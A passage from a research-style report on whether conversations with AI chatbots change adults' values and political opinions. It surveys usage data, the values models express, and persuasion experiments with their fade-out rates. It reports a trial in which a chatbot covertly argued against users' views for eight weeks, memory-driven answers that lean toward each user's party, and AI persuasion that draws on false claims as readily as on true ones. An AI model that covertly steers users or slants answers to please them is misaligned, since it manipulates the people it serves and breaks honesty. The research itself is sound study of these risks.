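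Slow pressure seems to affect values differently from sudden events. Helgason and Rehm used a British panel from 1991 to 2008 to compare people whose incomes stayed low, stayed high, rose or fell. At 16, people who would go on to have steadily low incomes already differed by about a third of a standard deviation in their core political values from those who would have steadily high incomes. By about 45, the gap had doubled. People who became rich grew more conservative but ended up near the middle, short of those who had always been rich.

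The gap grew by only about .01 standard deviations a year, which a study of one event over a few years could easily miss. But the study didn't assign incomes at random, so a taste for competition could have made someone both richer and more conservative by 45. If the effect is real, a condition that people live with every day can change adults substantially, even though single events hardly change them. Daily conversation with an AI system is more like a lasting condition, such as a steady income, than a single event, such as a wedding.

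### When a state teaches everyone the same thing

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new high school politics textbooks with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. The books put more emphasis on the rule of law and on orderly participation under Party leadership, and they warned about unregulated markets. Provinces switched in different years, and only for students entering high school, so two students from the same province who started a year apart could have studied different books.

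Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used these differences in timing in *Curriculum and Ideology*. They surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013 and compared the change between year groups in provinces that had switched with the change between the same year groups elsewhere. The new curriculum made students trust officials more, see China as more democratic and be more suspicious of free markets. The effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

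They also calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of people who adopted a view because of the message, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median was 8%. So if 50 students in a class of 100 would have lacked the view under the old books, about four of them gained it from the new ones. For comparison, Cantoni and colleagues cite estimates of 3% to 8% for the American channel Fox News.

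The government did not get everything it wanted. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change reliably, and their support for environmental protection moved slightly away from the government's goal. In Schwartz's terms, the reform changed attitudes to particular institutions, but the survey shows little sign that it changed anyone's ranking of basic values.

One objection is that students had only learned which answers were acceptable, without changing their views. Cantoni and colleagues reply that the survey was private and that many students were openly critical, with about 65% rating their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5. Trust in banks, charities and people in general did not rise, as it might have if students had merely become more agreeable. The sample is a bigger limitation, because only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates responded, and they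 were among the best students in the country, who had presumably learned their textbooks unusually well. But Peking University has a liberal reputation, so its students may have been harder to persuade than most.

The effects were still visible in students who had left school nearly four years earlier. This gives some support to the view that early influences last, but four years is too short to show that they last a lifetime. The reform also can't show whether young people were easier to teach than older adults, because no older adults had to study the new books.

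Germany provides a much longer test that included adults. From 1945 to 1990 the east of the country lived under communism and the west under capitalism. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005) compared the two populations after reunification and found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more, even after allowing for their economic interests. The difference was especially large in older cohorts, who had lived under communism for longer. The NBER's research summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, mentions indoctrination in schools as one possible cause.

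The comparison works only if the two populations were alike before the division and stayed comparable afterwards. That is doubtful, because millions of people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked state control may have been the most likely to leave. Length of exposure is also hard to separate from age. An East German born in 1930 spent 42 adult years under communism and one born in 1965 spent seven, but the first was also 35 years older.

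Reunification also changed adults' preferences, but slowly. It replaced nearly every public institution in East Germany, giving people new media, schools, employers and elections almost at once, and their preferences began to move towards those of West Germans. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that the gap remained 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed considerably. Evidence from people born after 1990 suggested that parents were passing on their preferences.

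In *Communist socialization and post-communist economic and political attitudes*, the political scientists Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2014) tried to separate age from exposure by combining surveys from many countries. A Russian aged 70 in 1995 had lived under communism from birth, while a Pole of the same age was already about 20 when it arrived. With enough such contrasts, researchers can estimate what a year under communism did at a given stage of life. In an article for Good Authority, a politics website, they report that each additional year under communism was associated with more support for state welfare and less support for democracy. Economic crises and weak institutions after communism explained little of the pattern.

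Pop-Eleches said in an interview for ZOiS's *Meet the Authors* that living through communism as an adult had done much to shape people's attitudes to democracy, welfare and markets. According to TRT World Research Centre's review of *Communism's Shadow*, the book that developed this research, adult exposure often mattered more than childhood exposure, contrary to findings elsewhere in the world. Gender equality was an exception. People who had lived under communism as adolescents supported it more, but the regimes left no consistent legacy on the issue overall.

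This is the strongest historical evidence against the view that only the young can be shaped. But it comes from comparing countries that differed in religion, wealth and much else, and statistical adjustment cannot account for all of those differences. The influence also did not work on everyone. According to the book, a year under communism had no additional effect on hostility to markets among Muslims who regularly attended services. Their religion seems to have protected them by providing a rival source of authority.

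### What carries over to AI

Chinese students had to learn the new textbooks because the university entrance exam tested their contents, and citizens of communist states could not opt out of the system they lived in. Chatbot users can stop using the chatbot, which should make AI a weaker influence on anyone who dislikes what it tells them. But compulsion can also provoke resistance. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that American policies to assimilate German immigrants in the early twentieth century backfired. People who choose to ask a chatbot for help may have less reason to resist.

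Communist governments also controlled most of what people could read and watch, whereas a chatbot competes with friends, newspapers and other chatbots. Influence does not seem to require a complete monopoly, since the textbooks changed Peking University students' views even though the students could find other views online. But those changes were modest, and the experience of religious Muslims suggests that a trusted alternative can cancel even a powerful influence. A single AI company with many users is therefore a poor match for a communist state, though the comparison would be closer if the leading systems all leaned the same way on some question.

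People in Eastern Europe lived under communism for more than forty years, but hardly anyone has spent much more than four years talking to a system like ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. If AI changed people as slowly as income seems to, by about .01 standard deviations a year, the total effect so far would be less than .05, too small for most surveys to detect. Over forty years it would approach half a standard deviation. Finding no effect today would therefore be weak evidence against a large effect over a lifetime.

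None of the precedents combined mass reach with dialogue. People who heard the same message could accept or reject it based on what they already believed, as young Democrats and Republicans did after Floyd's death. A chatbot might overcome a Republican's doubts about police reform by responding to them directly, or it might agree with whatever the user already believes. The historical effects would be too low an estimate of AI's influence in the first case and too high in the second.

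## Measuring who talks to AI, about what, and which values it voices

A chatbot can directly influence only the people who use it, and mainly on subjects they bring up. Surveys show fairly well who these people are. Researchers have more trouble finding out what users talk about and what the chatbot tells them, because the conversations are private and two people can get different answers to the same question.

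### Who uses chatbots

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults about their use of AI. The figures below come from Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

| Share of US adults who | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ever use a chatbot | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| use one daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
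| use one for news | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| use one for emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| read AI summaries in search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |

People in their thirties and forties are about as likely to use chatbots daily as people in their twenties, and there are more of them. Allowing for the size of each age group, roughly three-quarters of daily users in the United States are 30 or older, and about a quarter are 50 or older. Most daily users are therefore past the age at which attitudes change most. If chatbots can make adults' attitudes more open to change again, tens of millions of adults already use them enough for that to happen.

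People over 65 are the exception, since 77% never use a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about seven in ten non-users of all ages thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year. Researchers who want to know whether AI makes people more changeable in old age will have few regular users to study.

Chatbot use has grown in every age group. Between 2024 and 2026 it rose from 25% to 42% among people aged 50 to 64, and from 55% to 66% among those under 30. The true growth was probably larger, because Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one, which excludes people who tried one and stopped.

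Children use chatbots more than adults do, at least in Britain. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites a November survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, in which 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with about two-thirds of adults. In Ireland, the charity CyberSafeKids found that 55% of children aged 8 to 12 and 76% of those aged 12 to 15 used them. Pew found that about one in five American teenagers get news from chatbots. A child who starts at 8 will have talked to AI for nine years by 17, when Mannheim thought real questioning begins.

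In a survey by the Knight Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, 48% of high-school-age chatbot users said they felt freer to speak to chatbots than to the people in their lives. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) treats this as a finding about trust, but a teenager may confide in a chatbot because it won't gossip and still ignore its advice.

### Why estimates of election use vary so much

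Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, according to the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The lower figure comes from Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), in which 8% of 5,273 adults said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. That figure could leave out people who had asked only about the 2024 election or who planned to ask the night before voting.

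*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of registered voters in a May survey said they were likely to seek political information from chatbots. This figure measures intended use, and registered voters are more interested in politics than adults in general. The polling firm also recruited them through online advertisements and text messages. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that 10 to 15% of respondents in recent surveys use chatbots to learn about elections.

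The 40% figure comes from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. It is hard to believe for chatbots alone. Pew found in February that 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information of any kind, and only 13% used them for news. For the 40% to be true, nearly everyone who looked anything up with a chatbot would have had to ask about an election.

The gap would be easier to explain if people were also counting the AI summaries that appear above search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults see them at least sometimes, up from 65% a year earlier. A voter who searches for a candidate may read a paragraph written by AI without opening a chatbot. Pew's 8% is therefore the better guide to how many people discussed the 2026 elections with an AI system, but several times as many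 could have read something AI wrote about the elections. The discussions matter more for this report because a summary can't answer a reader's objections.

### What people talk about

Companies can measure chatbot use from their own records instead of relying on users' memories. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week before mid-October. About 5.75% of the American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, which is at most about 25 conversations in a sample of this size.

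Someone who starts 20 conversations a week has about 1,000 a year. At these rates, about 60 of them would touch on politics or social issues and five would be about elections. That is a meaningful amount of discussion for someone whose friends never argue with them. But the rates are based on counts of conversations rather than people, so a few users could be talking about politics every day while many never do.

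Political use also rises sharply around elections. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Election Day were about politics, and more than 5% were about elections. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Voters know little about such contests beforehand, so in Bartels and Jackman's model a single conversation could strongly affect their views.

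The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such voter, Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat in California, where 61 candidates were running for governor. He uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which candidates best matched his values. A chatbot could change how someone like him votes without changing his values.

The measured share of political conversations depends heavily on how researchers classify them. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an independent analysis of data from April and May 2026, found that politics made up only about 0.5% of American conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The time of year may explain part of the contrast with Anthropic's 5.75%, but the counting rule probably explains more. The lower figure includes only conversations mainly about politics, whereas Anthropic's includes any that touched on politics,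 policy or social issues. A student's request for help with an essay on housing policy, for example, might count as homework in the independent analysis but as politics in Anthropic's.

The same analysis found that nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. An explanation can still influence someone through what it includes and leaves out.

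Claude's users are also unlike the general public. In Pew's survey, 6% of adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT. Only 1% of people over 65 used Claude, compared with 10% of those under 30. ChatGPT's topic shares could be quite different.

### Personal advice

People also apply their values when they decide whether to take a job far from an ailing parent or forgive a friend. If a chatbot helps them decide, it may affect how they rank security, ambition and care for others, even though a topic count would list the conversation under careers or family rather than politics.

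Pew found that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 15% used them for news. Among people aged 50 to 64, 4% used them for support or advice and 13% for news. Adults under 30 were about twice as likely as those over 65 to get news from a chatbot, but ten times as likely to turn to one for support or advice. So if personal advice is what changes values, chatbots will mostly shape the values of young people, whereas political information reaches people of different ages much more evenly.

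Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested which values AI models favour in such cases. They took 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on the website Reddit. One person, for example, was choosing between moving to a city and staying in a small town. An AI model named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability. The researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values into four broad ones and asked three models to choose an option in every dilemma. They scored each value by how often it won against the other three:

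*R*(*i*) = (*R*(*ij*) + *R*(*ik*) + *R*(*il*)) / 3

Here *R*(*ij*) is the share of dilemmas between values *i* and *j* in which the model chose *i*. A value chosen 70% of the time against one alternative, 60% against another and 50% against the last would score .60.

All three models consistently preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection, so they would tend to favour the new city over staying near old friends. The scores don't show whether a human adviser would have chosen differently, and people who post on a careers forum may already want to leave. The models also had to choose without giving reasons, while a chatbot would normally discuss both options. Newer models have since replaced the three in the study, which included GPT-4o.

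### The values in the answers

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 AI models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, scoring both on Schwartz's ten values. It found a more complicated pattern than the Western, educated values many people expect models to reflect. They expect this because models learn from text that some groups have had far more opportunity to write than others.

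Their measure of the distance between two groups combines the difference in average values with the difference in how much the answers vary:

distance² = (difference in averages)² + difference in spread

The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the averages. The models were closest to a type of person, about a tenth of the survey's respondents, who cares a great deal about stimulation, power and self-direction. A model could still be nearer to Western countries than to others, but on this evidence it would not closely resemble any of them. Part of the distance may come from the method, because people answered a questionnaire about their own lives while the models responded to 625 designed scenarios.

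People usually value stimulation and self-direction less as they age. A chatbot that favours these values would push older users in the opposite direction, so its influence should be easier to distinguish from the effect of ageing.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the population of any country. This is not very striking, because one person's answers to a repeated question would also vary less than a nation's. The similarity between models from different companies matters more. A user who switches chatbots may encounter much the same values, but this does not show whether users' own values then grow more alike.

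Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, suggest how training could narrow the range of opinion. Suppose a share *p* of users hold the majority view on some question, and the model gives that view with probability *q*. If the model knows nothing about the user, the chance that its answer matches the user's opinion is:

match = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

If 60% of users hold the majority view, a model that gives each view in proportion to its popularity will match the user's view 52% of the time (.6 × .6 + .4 × .4 = .52), while one that always gives the majority view will match it 60% of the time. If training rewards matches, the view that 40% of users hold will disappear from the model's answers.

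Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 3.1 to answer questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants as members of particular American groups would. The models gave each group's minority opinions less often than real respondents did in a 2020 election survey. These are old models, and a chatbot can avoid the problem by setting out several positions instead of picking one. If a chatbot knows something about its users, it can also match the most people's opinions by telling each person what that person already thinks.

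### Answers that depend on the user

ChatGPT has a memory feature that draws on a user's earlier conversations. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested whether memory changed ChatGPT's political answers. They recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user installed a browser extension that put the same questions to their own ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even under the same setting, so repeating the questions let the researchers measure how much of the difference was chance.

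Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party, which is less than a tenth of a point on the scale. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a Republican's answer would be more pro-Republican than a Democrat's in about 56 of 100 pairings, instead of 50. The Center for Information Technology Policy calls the results preliminary.

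Of 576 answers to questions that asked for advice on how to vote, only 2 gave it outright. The sources and tone didn't differ much, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. Users would have trouble noticing this, since few of them see other people's answers.

The 0.10 refers to variation between answers, not between people's opinions, so it can't be compared with the shifts in attitudes after George Floyd's death. Reading slightly more favourable answers about their own party would probably change people's opinions very little in a week. But it would tend to confirm what they already believe and keep the parties apart, which is the opposite of reopening or convergence. The test was too short to show whether the lean grows as ChatGPT accumulates years of conversations with the same person.

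Chatbots may also lean the same way for everyone. According to Digital Trends, the Washington Post found that even Grok, which gave more right-leaning responses than other chatbots in the test, more often presented left-leaning arguments. A chatbot can have this general lean and also lean toward each user's politics, so a Republican might get answers that are a little to the left on average, but less so than a Democrat would.

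### Comparing the ways to measure exposure

| Method | What researchers can learn | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Who uses AI, by age and background | Wording, poor memory, careless or fake answers |
| Company records | What one product's users ask | Unrepresentative users; little about each person |
| Donated conversations | What a known person asked and read over time | Unusual volunteers, who may remove private material |
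| Browser extensions | What real accounts answer | Small samples; questions chosen by researchers |
| Programmatic queries | How many models answer many questions | No personal history; artificial prompts |

Survey errors distort results most when the behaviour is rare. If 8% of adults ask chatbots about an election and 5% of the rest say yes by mistake, the survey will show 12.6%. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns about fake respondents, who can add errors of this kind. Pew's panel has a different weakness. Its February survey had a cumulative response rate of only 3% across all stages of recruitment. Pew weights the answers to match the population on many characteristics, but people who join a panel may still be more or less interested in AI than those who refuse.

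Company records avoid these problems, but outsiders can usually see only what the company publishes. Anthropic has let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR run their own analyses of about 250,000 conversations. It limited its right to review their work to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. This makes the results more independent, but Claude's users may still be unrepresentative. The public data used in *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* give topics by month and region but not by age, so they can't show whether 19-year-olds and 55-year-olds ask about different things.

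Programmatic queries, in which software sends questions directly to a model, allow by far the largest tests. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tested 12 models almost every day for four months. It used more than 12,000 prompts and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. This method works well for comparing models and tracking how their answers change during a campaign. But the models have no history with a user, and they may lack the instructions and tools that companies build into their apps.

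The prompts can also make results misleading. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises an earlier audit for using prompts so restrictive that the model never declined to give an opinion, and for putting dozens of questions into one prompt, where they could affect each other's answers. The Reddit dilemmas were also restrictive, though less so, because the models had to pick one option. Users who ask for advice in their own words probably get answers that lean less clearly towards one value.

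Browser extensions capture answers from the real product, but the Princeton users were asking the researchers' questions, so someone who never discusses tariffs with ChatGPT still received an answer about tariffs. Researchers at MIT are also studying how election answers vary between users. They told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias.

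Donated conversations come closest to the data researchers need to study values over a lifetime. A volunteer can report their age and opinions and share months of real exchanges, so researchers can see which arguments the volunteer encountered and how often. But the people most affected by a chatbot may be those who have told it the most, and they have the strongest reasons not to donate their conversations.

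## Testing whether AI conversations move adults, and for how long

Usage figures can't show whether chatbots change anyone's mind, because people who discuss politics with a chatbot may differ from people who don't. Researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a position or to one that doesn't, and then comparing the two groups. In most of these experiments, adults have had one short conversation about one political question and answered the same survey question before and after it. Few researchers have asked the question again months later, and most have studied only conversations they set up themselves.

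### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to GPT-4.5 ended up about 10.5 points closer to its side than a control group. A 200-word message by the same model moved readers by 6.9 points, so being able to reply gives a chatbot some advantage.

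Giving the models participants' opinions, reasons or personal details to tailor their arguments increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence increased it by more than two points.

Later experiments suggest why facts help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones.

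If conversations persuade mainly by telling people things they haven't heard, they should have the least effect on subjects people have already heard a lot about. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of subject, the 2024 American presidential election, with 2,306 people. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In a smaller trial on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, people moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

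Bartels and Jackman's learning model predicts this difference, since most Americans had encountered far more considerations about Trump than about psychedelics. But it doesn't obviously explain the results from other countries. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in national elections, where people also already had plenty of information.

Even the small American effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in earlier presidential campaigns. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Talking to a chatbot raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared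 with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. But the video lasted at most a minute and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the comparison doesn't show which persuades more in the same amount of time.

Many adults give a different answer after an AI argues with them, which is evidence against the idea that adults' views are stable because nothing can move them. But Chen, Kalla and Le, like most researchers, measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so people may have returned to their original answers by the following week.

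### How quickly the effects fade

A month after the first of their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. In the American election trial, Lin and colleagues found that about 34% of the effect remained after 41 days.

Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, guarded against this by disguising the follow-up. First, 811 Americans discussed military aid to Ukraine with a chatbot that either argued for a moderate position or stayed neutral. About a month later, 70% of them answered the same question in a survey that appeared to be unrelated and run by someone else. The effect was still statistically significant, so it probably wasn't only due to participants trying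 to please the researchers.

A single follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect will last. Suppose that a conversation moves people by 10 points and that 4 points, or 40%, remain after a month. If the effect keeps shrinking at that rate, the share left after *t* months is:

share left = 0.4ᵗ

Suppose a conversation with an AI shifts adults' views by 10 points, and 4 points remain after a month. If the effect keeps shrinking by 60% each month, about 0.002% of it (0.4¹²) would remain after a year, which is too little to measure. But if it fades for a few weeks and then levels off, all 4 points could still be there after a year, or after ten. A survey at one month would find 4 points in both cases.

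Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer in their 2026 experiments, following up with 2,782 participants 5 to 10 months after the conversations (median 10). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

If the AI's 12.9-point effect had shrunk to 40% of its previous size each month, it would have ended at about 0.001 points. If it had levelled off at 40% of its original size, it would have ended at about 5.2 points. The margin of error around the actual result runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which excludes both. This is only a rough test, because the 40% comes from different experiments with an older model. The table adds two other paths that fit both follow-ups.

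| Path | Left after 1 month | After 10 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decay | 40% | 0.01% | nothing |
| Plateau after the first month | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Fast decay down to a lasting remainder | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| Fast decay at first, then 11% a month | 40% | 14% | 0.04% |

About a seventh of the effect is lasting if the decay levels off, but none of it is if the decay slowly continues. Another survey two years after the conversations could help show which is happening, because about 1.8 points would remain in the first case and 0.4 in the second. It would need a larger sample than Hackenburg and colleagues had to detect that difference.

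Follow-ups can also mislead when the comparison group changes. In a trial by Corbett and Tangen, a chatbot tried to correct a misconception that participants held, and its advantage over a neutral chatbot had shrunk two months later. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) traces this to a 6-point rise again in belief among people who had talked to the correcting chatbot and a fall of nearly 10 points among those who had talked to the neutral one. More than half of the apparent fading therefore came from the neutral group. Dropouts may explain part of this, since 20% of the neutral group had left the study by then, compared with 12% of the other group.

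A fading effect could still matter if the conversations kept coming. Suppose that someone has one persuasive conversation a month, that each adds 10 points, and that 40% of the total survives until the next. The shift immediately after each conversation would settle at:

10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

The shift would fall to 6.7 points just before the next conversation. This person's opinion would stay shifted as long as the conversations continued and return to normal within a few months after they stopped. For someone who talks to the same system for forty years, this temporary shift would differ little in practice from a lasting one.

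The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first. That is doubtful if conversations persuade by supplying new facts, because a chatbot would eventually run out of them. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

### Beliefs, feelings and moral judgments

Some effects of AI conversations fade much faster than others. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The researchers added correction data in September 2026, and the summary in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* now gives 2,044 people in the main analyses, so the original figures are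 approximate.

Beliefs like these may last because they rest on facts. Someone who learns that a famous photograph was a fake has a reason for doubt as long as they remember it. Warmer feelings towards political opponents may fade sooner because they depend less on facts. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a chatbot for five minutes about either cats and dogs or how Republicans think about the environment. The conversation about Republicans made participants much warmer towards them, but most of the effect had gone within a week.

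A change in how people hold their opinions could matter more than a change in any one opinion. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI raised people's intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they may be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was about 0.41 standard deviations after 14 days and had not detectably faded. If people like Martin, the fictional 55-year-old, became permanently readier to doubt themselves, later arguments might move them more easily. But two weeks is too short to show that the change lasts, and people who say they are open to correction don't always change their minds when someone corrects them.

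Moral judgments are closer to values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Participants then discussed four acts with a chatbot that argued for a different rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. When the persuasive chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for more lenient ones, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later.

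The design makes these numbers hard to interpret. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it nearly always pushed towards the middle. Ratings that are extreme partly by chance tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The acts in the control condition had an average rating of about 5.4, so their ratings had little room to drift in the same way. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this explanation out with additional analyses. But only 26 people contributed to the stricter-judgment result, and two weeks later there was no clear overall effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

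The participants' average age was also 23. Even if the effect is real and lasts, it would show only that people in their impressionable years changed their judgments of particular acts, not that settled adults changed what they value.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conversations where people mostly chose their own subjects. They built a chatbot app with features like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot in one group covertly argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income,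 a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. People in one of these two groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The people who completed that survey averaged 48 years old, and about 83% were 30 or older. The trial therefore mostly tested adults past the age when attitudes change most.

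| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in feeling of bias | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

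The covert effect was small, and its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. It was statistically significant only on the one-sided test the team had planned in advance. The change of one percentage point in support could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave users in every group an economic news story and suggested economic topics for conversation, which helped raise the final share to 60%.

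To estimate the effect on people who did encounter it, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who heard the intended argument:

effect on those who heard it = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The paper's own figure is 0.068, obtained by dividing by 51% rather than 60% because some mentions of basic income didn't clearly argue the intended side. The method assumes that the covert instructions could change people's views only through these conversations. Even among people who heard the argument, the effect was less than a fifth as large as in the open conversation.

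The effect also didn't seem to build up. Estimates from weekly surveys during the eight weeks stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations. The researchers found no larger effect among people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument, even though this group later heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the group with the fewest openings.

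This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it sounds. If each persuasive conversation added the same amount, about 0.03 standard deviations, the two groups would differ by only about that much, which the trial wasn't precise enough to detect. And since many people first heard the argument in the last three weeks, little effect would have accumulated by the time of the earlier surveys.

Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the control groups did and sent about as many messages. Users didn't leave within the eight weeks, though a company that did the same thing might eventually lose some.

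The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long the effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, the trial didn't measure how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

An earlier pilot on the same app offers a partial substitute. The team paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced view. The argument for social media shifted an index of five opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later, to between 0.06 and 0.08 over the following weeks, and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. This roughly fits steady decay, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

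The pilot also fits the idea that factual beliefs are easier to change than policy views. People became less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, and this change was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks later. Their support for banning children under 16 from social media barely changed at any point.

### Two readings of the small effect

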